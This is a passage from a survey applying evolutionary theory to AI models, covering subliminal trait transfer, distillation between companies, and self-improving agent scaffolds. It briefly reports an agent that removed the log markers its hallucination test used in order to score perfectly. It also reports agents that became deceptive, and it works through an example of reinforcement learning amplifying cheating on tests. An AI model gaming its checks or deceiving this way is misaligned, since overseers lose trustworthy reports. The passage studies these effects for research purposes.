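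The copy can also be inaccurate. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colours and found that a student sometimes acquired a stronger preference for another colour than for its teacher's. These errors followed a pattern in which similar traits tended to transfer to one another. This resembles mutation that produces some variants more often than others.

An inherited trait may also appear only in particular circumstances. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals when given the same prompt, but in only 0.9% when given Qwen's default prompt. The effect also depended on the size of the adapter, and it vanished when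 Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. They therefore consider it a fragile by-product of training with adapters.

### Copy fidelity between model families

Researchers dispute whether subliminal learning strictly requires a shared start. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it does, because the teacher converts a preference into numbers essentially arbitrarily, and only a student with the same internal structure can recover the preference from them. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with small open models, mostly from the Pythia family, that share only some of their history. They also found transfer when they trained all the weights, contrary to the adapter explanation.

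Each teacher favoured some animal and wrote number sequences. Control students learned from an unbiased model's numbers instead. In the table, a run counts as a success only if the student favoured the animal more than every control student did. Successes would rarely exceed 5% of runs by chance.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
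| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

So transfer can occur without a shared start, but most such runs fail and the successful ones show only small effects. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to come after the student had trained so long that its general language ability had declined, so these figures may not hold for practical distillation.

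The difference between same-model and cross-model transfer largely disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of the 30 pairs they tried, including pairs from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. But this method needs the teacher's full probabilities and a compatible way of dividing text into tokens. A company distilling a rival's model through its public service usually has only the text.

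Ordinary text can carry more traits between model families than numbers can. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) takes existing pairs of preferred and rejected replies and uses a program to select those where a hidden instruction (for example, to be extremely sycophantic) would make the teacher favour the preferred reply more strongly. Training on the selected pairs makes a student more sycophantic even if it is a different model from the teacher. The meaning of the text probably helps, since different models learn much the same language.

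A teacher's copy fidelity also depends on the student. In the on-policy tests, a Pythia model with 160 million weights passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion, but acquired little from any of them. Hidden traits are most likely to accumulate in a company's own line of models, where teachers and students often come from the same base. A student from another family will mostly inherit the traits visible in the teacher's text.

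### Distillation across company lines

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek openly distilled its reasoning model, R1, into other companies' models. It fine-tuned six of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The resulting models inherited their weights from Alibaba or Meta and much of their way of reasoning from DeepSeek. Biologists would call the inheritance from DeepSeek horizontal transmission.

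Other cases are disputed. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had evaded OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

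Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 in July, and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of large-scale distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also described distillation as widespread in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). By the end of September, OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

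Documents from China support the general claim that its developers train on the outputs of American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this. In one case from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 examples from OpenAI's o1 and, with help from a second OpenAI model, turned them into 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to Radar Digital's *China expands use of US AI models for training* (2026).

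Traits also move from Chinese models to American ones. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model. Cursor's coding model, Composer 2, is more closely related to Kimi K2.5 because Cursor built it directly on that model.

Records of accounts and exchanges can show that text left the teacher's company, but not how much the student learned from it. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Florian Brand, an engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, considers the concern largely overblown because distillation makes up only a small part of training. A small part could still matter a great deal, since ten examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Only the student's developer can test the effect directly, by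 retraining the student without the teacher's text and comparing the two versions.

Distillation also lets a trait succeed when the company that produced it does not. If Moonshot's models learn Claude's way of planning a programming task through distillation, the trait gains copies while Anthropic may lose customers. Anthropic therefore has reason to prevent such distillation, and OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' outputs to build competitors. A behaviour that is easy to learn from text could spread through the industry against its original developer's wishes.

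### What a new flagship model inherits

When a company trains a new flagship model from random weights, the old model's weights may contribute nothing. The new model usually resembles the old one anyway. Engineers reuse much of the training data and the code that filters it, and they judge the result with many of the same tests. Written rules of behaviour, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, also carry over. Staff also use what they learned from earlier training runs, much of it unwritten.

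The old model may also write or grade some of the new model's training data, which is distillation again. But the new model starts from different random weights, so the old model's hidden preferences should transfer only weakly through text. Preferences that show in the text, or in how the old model grades answers, can transfer much more easily.

An experiment by Dalla Riva shows that selection can act on the recipe alone. Very small language models learned to predict text that included code in Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets. The inherited trait was the share of this code that kept its brackets; a program removed them from the rest. Fitness depended on a test of whether a model found correctly bracketed code more predictable than the same code with its brackets shuffled. Models that never saw brackets scored about zero, those trained with a share of 10% scored 0.46,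 and those trained with a share of 100% scored 0.78. Over 25 generations of selection, the average share in the population rose from 47% to 89%. In this experiment, the recipe setting is the replicator and the trained model is the interactor.

### The recipe as replicator and the firm as interactor

Economists had a theory of this kind by 1982, when Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter published *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. They compared a company's routines, its regular ways of producing, hiring, investing and doing research, to genes. Routines persist from year to year, and a company opening a new plant tries to copy the routines of an existing one. Profitable companies grow, so their routines govern a larger share of the industry. Unprofitable companies shrink or search for better routines, sometimes by imitating rivals. Nelson and Winter readily called the theory Lamarckian,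 because companies pass on what they have learned.

The theory fits AI companies fairly well. Customers and investors deal with the company as a whole, including its prices and reputation, and their money determines whether it can afford another training run. The company is therefore the interactor, and its training recipe is what it reuses. Suppose two companies start with equal computing power, and one triples it every year while the other doubles it. After two years, the first company uses its recipe on 9/13, or 69%, of their combined computing power, even if neither recipe has changed.

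The theory also explains the difference between reusing a recipe and imitating it from outside. A company that repeats its own training run has the code, the records and the people who did it before. A rival sees only the finished product and has to fill the gaps with its own methods, such as distilling the product's outputs.

There are several reasons to doubt that the whole recipe is a replicator. A replicator must pass on its structure largely intact, but companies change many parts of a recipe between flagship models. They also choose the changes deliberately, often after small-scale experiments, so in a Price equation for whole companies, most of the improvement will appear in the transmission term and little in the selection term. The population is also tiny. Only a few companies train frontier models, and each releases a new generation perhaps once or twice a year, so one failed training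 run or one good deal on chips could affect a company's success more than a real difference in recipes. Success also depends heavily on money and distribution, which aren't part of the recipe.

Ideas also spread between companies as engineers change employers and publish papers. Dalla Riva lists architectural features and training methods that have spread this way, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. A successful method can therefore spread even if the company that invented it fails.

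These objections count more against the whole recipe than against its parts. A data filter or a training method can pass unchanged through several generations and several companies, and engineers can test it against alternatives while holding the rest of the recipe fixed. Much of the selection on such a part happens inside a company, where the interactor is the small test model that an engineer trains with it. Companies still matter because they pay for the tests and decide which results to use. But a search for adaptations built up over many rounds of selection should start with the reusable parts, because the complete recipe for a flagship model rarely stays the same long enough to accumulate them.

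### Is training one model a form of selection?

Dalla Riva classes training as development, like a fawn growing up, and uses "selection" only for what happens when people copy, modify or abandon whole trained models and lineages. Training looks rather like evolution because it improves a model through millions of small changes. But the training program has one set of weights at a time and calculates how to change it, rather than maintaining a population of variants that leave different numbers of successors.

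The Price equation gives the same result if the unit is the whole model. The weights before a training step are then the ancestor, and the weights after it are the descendant. With only one ancestor, fitness cannot vary, so the covariance term is zero and all the change is in the transmission term.

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, use the word selection differently in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They apply it to patterns of computation inside a model that influence what it does. A pattern is selected if it gains influence over the model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model tries a task many times, and training strengthens the patterns behind the attempts that earned a high reward.

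The mathematics of some reinforcement learning supports this usage. Let $p_0(y)$ be the probability that the model behaves in way $y$ before training, and $r(y)$ the reward. In a common method that penalises departures from the original model, the ideal result of training is

$$p(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} p_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as the rule $q_i' = q_i w_i/\bar{w}$ behind the Price equation, with $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the fitness. Suppose that a model cheats on 1% of its attempts at a programming test, and that cheating earns one more point of reward than honest work. With $\beta = 0.2$, cheating is about 148 times as fit, and its share rises to 60%.

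Behaviours are less independent than the formula suggests. They all depend on the same weights, so strengthening one can change others that earned no reward, as in emergent misalignment. A pattern also doesn't have offspring in the ordinary sense. It becomes more or less influential within one model, and its copies would be hard to count because it is hard to decide where one pattern ends and another begins.

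Both usages are acceptable if the author names the unit. Selection also happens within animals as they develop. When a deer catches an infection, the immune cells that bind best to the germ multiply fastest, but the deer's fawns do not inherit those cells. A trained model's patterns do pass on, because every instance and fine-tuned derivative starts from the finished weights. Training can therefore make a trait a large part of one model's behaviour, and copying can then spread it much further, even if different people control the two processes.

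### AI's part in building successors

AI systems already play a substantial and growing part in designing the next generation, as Harris notes. But a model that does a small share of this work could pass on more of its traits than one that does a large share. On Godfrey-Smith's definition, an old model passes on a trait only if it helped produce the new model in a way that explains their similarity. If Claude writes the same data-loading code that an engineer would have written, the next Claude inherits nothing in particular from its predecessor. But if Claude chooses between training examples or grades the new model's answers, its preferences can shape the new model's.

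Automation also changes how companies store their recipes. A company can lose an engineer's hunches when the engineer leaves, but it can make exact copies of an agent's instructions, notes and records of past experiments. As agents take over more of the work, more of the recipe is stored as text, so its copy fidelity should rise. The old model also becomes part of the recipe, since the same instructions may lead to a different successor if another model carries them out. People still decide which successors to train and run, and Harris includes this arrangement in his theory of AIs that design their own descendants. But staff who approve an agent's choice of training data without examining it closely may pass on preferences that nobody at the company chose.

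## Prompts and scaffolds that evolve around a fixed model

Two agents with identical weights can behave differently, because a model's output depends on its input as well as its weights. Suppose one agent has a system prompt with an instruction to check every answer, and another has an instruction to reply at once. Copying the first prompt into a new agent produces another agent that checks its answers, so the difference is heritable even though it lies entirely in the scaffold.

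*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) represents such an agent as a pair, $(\theta, \Sigma_t)$. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed, while the scaffold $\Sigma_t$ changes with each generation $t$. Because the weights don't vary, they can't covary with fitness, so selection in this population can act only on the scaffolds. A prompt affects customers and test results only through what the model does with it, so the interactor is the model and scaffold together, while the replicator is the scaffold or some part of it. *EvoIn* (2026) cites measurements in which changing the scaffold shifted a single model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points.

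Scaffolds also pass the test Dawkins used to argue that organisms are not replicators, which is whether a change to the original is passed on to its copies. If an engineer rewrites a line of a prompt, later copies contain the new line.

### An experimental market

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, built a small economy in which only the system prompt could evolve. Each run lasted 25 rounds and had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each round, all the agents received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The first 20 prompts were variations on a plain instruction to answer arithmetic questions and submit the result with a tool.

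Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for every token it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To replace it, a program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and asked Claude to rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation", and the new agent inherited only the rewritten prompt.

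The agents had no information about the payment rules, no feedback and no memory of earlier rounds, and the model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the market. Strategy therefore cannot explain the results.

An agent breaks even in the first market if it gets 80% of its answers right, and in the second if it writes 100 tokens per answer. At the start, the agents got 37% right and wrote about 310 tokens per answer, so the average agent was losing more than 200 units a round in either market and would go bankrupt in the fifth round. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

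| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 | Share of the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

The control had no payments or bankruptcies. Each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen survivors. Neither accuracy nor token use changed significantly (p = 0.117 and 0.129 after correction for multiple tests). But accuracy rose by 29 points, and ten runs may be too few to show that a rise of that size is significant. Pilgrim and colleagues cannot rule out a bias in the rewriting itself, which seems to have made prompts more elaborate.

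As much as half of the 57-point rise in the first market could therefore have happened without selection. The share is probably smaller, because this market replaced only 0.74 agents a round on average, compared with two in the control, so its prompts were rewritten fewer times. Its final accuracy was significantly higher than the control's, but its token use was not. The second market provides clearer evidence of selection, because its accuracy fell to 10% even though rewriting alone, if anything, raised accuracy.

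The family trees support this. Chance alone eliminated about 13 of the 20 founding lineages in the control. Charging for tokens eliminated nearly all 20, and every surviving agent descended from a single founder in eight of the ten runs, compared with none in the control.

The inherited material is English, so anyone can read what spread. Prompts from the last rounds contained lines such as "Double-check your calculations" and "you think out loud" where errors cost money, and "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory" where tokens did. The wording kept changing because each new prompt was a rewrite, but the successors still inherited a tendency to show their working or leave it out. Godfrey-Smith's account allows for this loose inheritance, which was enough to transform both populations in 25 rounds.

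The experiment covers one model and one kind of task, and the team adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot. The agents could not trade or communicate, which leaves out much of what happens in a real market, and the researchers wrote the rule for which agents reproduced. At 160 tokens per answer, the average agent in the second market was still losing 60 units a round, so its population was probably still adapting. Few customers would knowingly keep paying for answers that are wrong nine times out of ten, but Pilgrim and colleagues point out that in some fields customers cannot or do not check the answers.

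### Correlated traits

The second market did not select for or against accuracy directly, but accuracy still collapsed. This happened because Claude multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out the steps, which takes more tokens. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. The correlation was almost as strong in the control, so selection did not create it.

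The Price equation shows how a trait with no price can change anyway. Let $T$ be the number of tokens an agent writes and $A$ its accuracy, and suppose that fitness falls steadily with tokens, so that $w = a - bT$. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w, A) = -b\,\mathrm{Cov}(T, A)$$

Accuracy does not appear in the formula for fitness, but if accuracy rises with token use while fitness falls with it, accuracy covaries negatively with fitness and selection lowers it. Biologists call this kind of characteristic a correlated trait. In the same way, wolves that catch the slower deer may be selecting for deer with long, thin legs that break easily.

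A company could protect accuracy by rewarding it too, but Pilgrim and colleagues did not test a market that rewarded both traits. They also chose two traits whose connection researchers already understood. A company that rewards its agents for speed or customer ratings may not know what else it is selecting for. Training models for human approval, for example, can make them more sycophantic and less accurate.

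The correlation depends on the model, so it may not hold for another. If another model could multiply five-digit numbers correctly without writing out the steps, the same penalty on tokens would still favour prompts that elicit no written steps, but accuracy would suffer little. Someone who read only the prompts could not predict the effect on accuracy.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Rewriting in the market was blind, because the model could not predict which changes would help. Coding agents can do better, since their scaffolds are programs and they can write programs. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change would help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests instead.

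Their system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its own code. The system tests the child on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well. A child joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

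After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks the team used from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The model's weights never changed, but the agents had, among other things, improved their editing tool so it could replace a particular piece of text instead of a whole file, and started making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

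Agents are never removed from the archive, so an agent's fitness is the number of children it leaves. The rule for choosing parents deliberately weakens selection by lowering a parent's chance of being chosen again with each child it has, which gives weaker agents a chance to reproduce. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored worse than their own parents. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest working agent, the results were worse. They were also worse when the original agent wrote all the modifications, so the agents' improvements seem to have also made them better at modifying agents.

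The agents could not change the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the tests. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* regards the system as breeding because its designers decided what counted as success.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from selection. When a parent analyzes its failures and writes a better child, the gain belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation. Ren and colleagues built ELITE, a system that does not select by test results. In each generation, a model proposes several improvements to the current agent and builds each one separately. It then reads the code and combines the compatible changes into a single successor. The system checks that the code runs but never tests a candidate on a coding task.

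On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of the benchmark, ELITE raised the agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6% without comparing any scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% from the same start, a difference of less than one task. Some selection remains in ELITE, because the model reads the changes and decides which to keep. Performance collapsed without the checks. The result suggests that in these systems, well-aimed variation can produce most of the improvement that would have to come from selection if variation were blind.

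### An agent's score and its descendants' success

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent that codes well will also be good at improving its own code, and so will have good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption and found it holds only weakly. Their own system scores an agent mainly by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. The biologist Julian Huxley used the term for branches of the tree of life, such as the mammals.

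If the members of agent $a$'s clade have passed $n_s$ tests and failed $n_f$ in total, the estimate of the agent's potential is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_f}$$

Suppose agent A has passed 6 of its 10 tests, and its children have passed 8 of 40. Agent B has passed 4 of 10, and its children 24 of 40. A has the better score on its own, but when each agent is counted together with its children, A's clade has passed 14 of 50 tests and B's has passed 28 of 50. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore usually choose B as the next parent. The choice is partly random, so that agents with few test results still have a chance of being chosen.

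Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on completed runs, measuring each agent's potential by the score of its best descendant. They left the branch containing that descendant out of the clade's estimate, so that the estimate did not include the result it was meant to predict. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure had a correlation of 0.285 with an agent's potential, and the clade measure had a correlation of 0.778. These figures give more weight to agents with more test results. With equal weights, the correlations were 0.406 and 0.512, so the clade measure's advantage was much smaller.

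The better guide led to somewhat better agents. From a starting score of 40%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% (34 tasks) and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% (32 tasks). The difference in computing time was larger, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231. On Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine improved from 20.3% to 30.5%, and the Darwin Gödel Machine improved from 20.3% to 27.1%.

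The archive keeps an exact copy of every agent, so the system can return to an old one and have it reproduce again because of what its descendants achieved. In nature, by the time a doe's great-granddaughters turn out to be exceptionally fast, she is dead and cannot have more fawns. A capacity to produce good descendants therefore spreads in nature only as those descendants multiply.

Agents can also learn from other lineages. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a system in which an agent that has failed a task can read the record of how an agent from another lineage approached it, then rewrite its own code. This is a loose form of horizontal transmission, because the agent borrows the method without copying the other agent's files. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the full system raised the score from 50.8% to 93.2%. Without borrowing between lineages, it reached 74.6%, although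 the team did few repeat runs.

### Inheriting what an agent has learned

In the market experiment, an agent that found a better method while solving a problem could not pass it on, because the program copied only its prompt. Other agents can change their scaffolds as they work. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one, Live-SWE-Agent, that modifies its own tools while fixing software. If the user saves the modified tools, the next agent starts with them and so inherits some of what the first agent learned.

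Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, calculate how much difference this makes. In their model, each individual chooses between two actions, and only one action succeeds in each generation, the same one for everyone. If the first action succeeds with probability $p$, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction $p$ of its members choose it. A lineage whose members all choose the same action eventually dies out.

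Lo and Zhao then suppose that $p$ changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage with the new best behaviour, and the rest still choose the first action 40% of the time. They count the generations until the population's loss of growth falls to 1% of its initial level.

With Darwinian evolution, behaviour within each lineage never changes, so the population has to wait for the rare lineage to take over. This takes 145 generations on average. The rare lineage's advantage in growth, $\Delta$, is about 0.081 per generation, and the delay due to its rarity is roughly

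$$\frac{\ln 10{,}000}{0.081} \approx 114 \text{ generations}$$

If nobody had the new behaviour at the start, the population would never adapt, because the model has no mutation.

With Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned. If $f_t$ is the share of a lineage that chooses the first action in generation $t$, learning changes it as follows:

$$f_{t+1} = f_t + \lambda\,(0.6 - f_t)$$

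With $\lambda = 0.1$, each generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The loss of growth is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so each generation multiplies the loss by about 0.81, and after 22 generations it is down to 1% of its initial value. The rare lineage hardly matters any more, since the other lineages can catch up with it.

In what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, the lineage also tries variants of its behaviour before learning and keeps the best. Even one variant per generation, which closes a random share of the gap, at most half, cuts the time to 6.2 generations, and ten cut it to 3.9.

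Inherited learning is faster in the long run only if $\lambda$ exceeds $1 - e^{-\Delta}$, or about 0.078 here. Since $\lambda$ depends on both how much an individual learns and how much of that its successors receive, a good learner that keeps poor notes could have a $\lambda$ below this level. But even with $\lambda = 0.05$, the population would reach the 1% mark in about 45 generations, much sooner than under Darwinian evolution, because it would not have to wait for the rare lineage.

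The model assumes that learning always moves behaviour in the right direction, which isn't guaranteed for real agents. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) had one agent improve another's scaffold and let it rewrite its own instructions and tools between rounds. When the improving agent could not test its changes before submitting them, it wrote mistaken lessons into its own scaffold, and the other agent's score fell from 34.0% to 31.8%. When it could run a trial first, the final score was 41.1%. When the improving agent's own scaffold stayed fixed, its best versions of the other agent scored 39.2% without trials and 39.8% with them. Rewriting itself therefore led to worse results without trials and slightly better results with them, though each figure comes from a single run of evolution.

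Trials don't help if they measure the wrong thing. Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target, say 0.55 instead of 0.6. Learning and search then move the lineage to 0.55 while the evaluator records steady progress, and more variants only get it there sooner. Only natural selection can correct the mistake, because the few individuals at 0.6 still leave more offspring in the real environment. By Lo and Zhao's formula, their advantage is only about 0.5% per generation, so these individuals would need around 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population.

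Lo and Zhao recount that one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which was supposed to stop hallucinating its use of tools, got a perfect score by removing the log markers that the test used to detect these hallucinations. An agent's descendants would inherit a trick like this along with any real improvements. In a separate experiment, agents that bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after each round became deceptive.

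### Replacing the model

AI companies release new models every few months, so an evolved scaffold will often outlast the model it evolved with. Replacing the model leaves the replicator (the scaffold) intact but changes the interactor (the agent). The scaffold's advantage may disappear if it depended on the match with the old model. Otherwise, the new agent should keep that advantage, as in the earlier example where one scaffold was better with either model.

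Several teams have tested this by freezing an evolved scaffold and running it with a different model. The table compares each evolved scaffold with the one it started from, both running on the same new model. The last row comes from *HarnessCompass* (2026), which also evolves scaffolds for coding agents.

| Source | Evolved with | Moved to | Score with original scaffold | Score with evolved scaffold |
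|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| *HarnessCompass* | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.6% |

The gains in the first four rows probably overstate how well scaffolds transfer, because these tests included tasks used to evolve the scaffold. The last row uses 450 tasks that were not used to evolve it. On those tasks, the evolved scaffold added 8.8 points with GPT-5.4 and 3.4 with Claude, so about two fifths of the benefit carried over to Claude.

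A scaffold evolved with one model can also help an unrelated model. *HarnessNet* (2026) evolved scaffolds with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B for ALFWorld, a simulated household in which agents carry out chores. With these scaffolds, a model from Google's Gemma family completed 68.8% of the tasks, and a model fine-tuned from Qwen3.5-9B completed 49.5%. Without a scaffold, both failed most of the tasks.

Wang, Ge and colleagues got the least encouraging results. They evolved ten scaffolds with a small model, then tested them with two other models on tasks that hadn't been used during evolution. On average, the scaffolds made almost no difference. With DeepSeek V3.2, eight of the ten did worse than the scaffold they had evolved from.

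One of the ten, however, raised the score of Qwen3-Coder-480B from 13.9% to 21.0%, and the team traced the gain to file editing. With the original scaffold, this model edited files through shell commands, and quotation marks in the code often broke the commands. The evolved scaffold had an editing tool that avoided the problem, and the model used it on all 108 tasks. In the eight tasks that went from failure to success, a broken command had caused the failure. The scaffold from the team's full system, in which the improving agent also rewrote its own scaffold, contained corrections for the small model's habits and did not help the larger model.

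The parts of a scaffold differ in how widely they can spread. A tool that removes a common obstacle can succeed with many models, but a reminder that corrects an error one model tends to make may become useless at the next release. Parts also seem to differ in how well they carry over to new tasks. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) found that scaffolds moved from one programming language to another helped in 18 of 20 pairings. Scaffolds that had evolved separately for different languages shared many general working rules but almost no specific commands or file paths.

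A scaffold that fits a new model badly can improve with further evolution. Wang, Ge and colleagues moved one such scaffold to Qwen3-Coder-480B, where it scored 16.0% at first and 22.8% after two more rounds of evolution. For each new model, the best result from an inherited scaffold beat the best from starting again.

Developers can also avoid the problem by moving the improvement into the weights. *EvoIn* takes records of an agent working with an evolved scaffold, rewrites them as if the agent had used the original one, and trains the model on the result. The model can then follow the improved procedure even if the evolved scaffold is deleted, and every exact copy of its weights carries the trait.

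## Copying that runs through users and other models

Developers usually copy scaffolds deliberately, as files, but text can also spread when nobody has set up a system to copy it. A model may read a passage and write something similar, or a user may paste one chatbot's message into another, and either can lead to further copies. The passage can still be a replicator under Godfrey-Smith's definition, with models and people as the copying machinery. But instances of the same model often write similar things without having read each other's work, so resemblance between two texts is weak evidence that one descends from the other.

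### Strategies passed between generations of agents

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early experiment in which language models inherited strategies from one another. Twelve agents each started with 10 units of a resource. In every round, half of them were donors, and each recipient received double what its donor gave up. Roles alternated, and no two agents met twice, so an agent gained from giving only if strangers rewarded it. To make such rewards possible, donors saw what share the recipient had given in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. After 12 rounds, the average holding would be 30,720 units if everyone always gave everything, and 10 if nobody gave anything.

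Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a game over ten generations, and repeated this five times for each of three models. Each agent wrote its strategy in one sentence before the game. The six richest agents survived into the next generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and were told to adapt this advice into strategies of their own.

On average, only the groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew richer over the generations, and two of their five runs failed to establish cooperation. In those two, the first generation gave 44% and 47% of its resources on average, compared with 50% to 54% in the successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation depends on initial giving above some threshold, though five runs are too few to confirm this. Groups running Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes improved and then crashed, and all five GPT-4o groups became slightly poorer.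 Letting agents give up resources to destroy another agent's helped the Claude groups, which hardly used the option, but made the Gemini groups, which used it in 14% of encounters, poorer.

It is unclear how much of this was selection. Selection should have made survivors more generous than the agents they outlasted, while rewriting should have made newcomers more generous than the survivors whose advice they read. The best Claude run shows signs of both, since survivors were increasingly generous in six generations and newcomers were often more generous than survivors. GPT-4o newcomers were often less generous than survivors. The agents also knew that the richest half would survive, so newcomers could have improved their strategies by reasoning. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the design cannot rule out biased rewriting because it lacks a neutral control.

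A later experiment, reported in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), avoids the problem by not letting the models rewrite anything. Four newer models wrote strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompt styles. A simulation then gave each of 12 agents one of the three attitudes and copied the more successful attitudes exactly until one had taken over. If success made no difference, an attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share.

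When each attitude started with a third of the agents, the cooperative one took over in 39% to 70% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, and the aggressive one in 2% to 27%. That is good evidence of selection for cooperation. Zúñiga Bolívar also started some populations with two thirds aggressive agents and gave every move a 10% chance of flipping. Aggression then took over in 52% to 77% of runs. Chance alone would give 67%, so the errors mostly removed cooperation's advantage. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models. Its predecessor GPT-4o had done worst in the donor game, but the games differ, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's models have changed.

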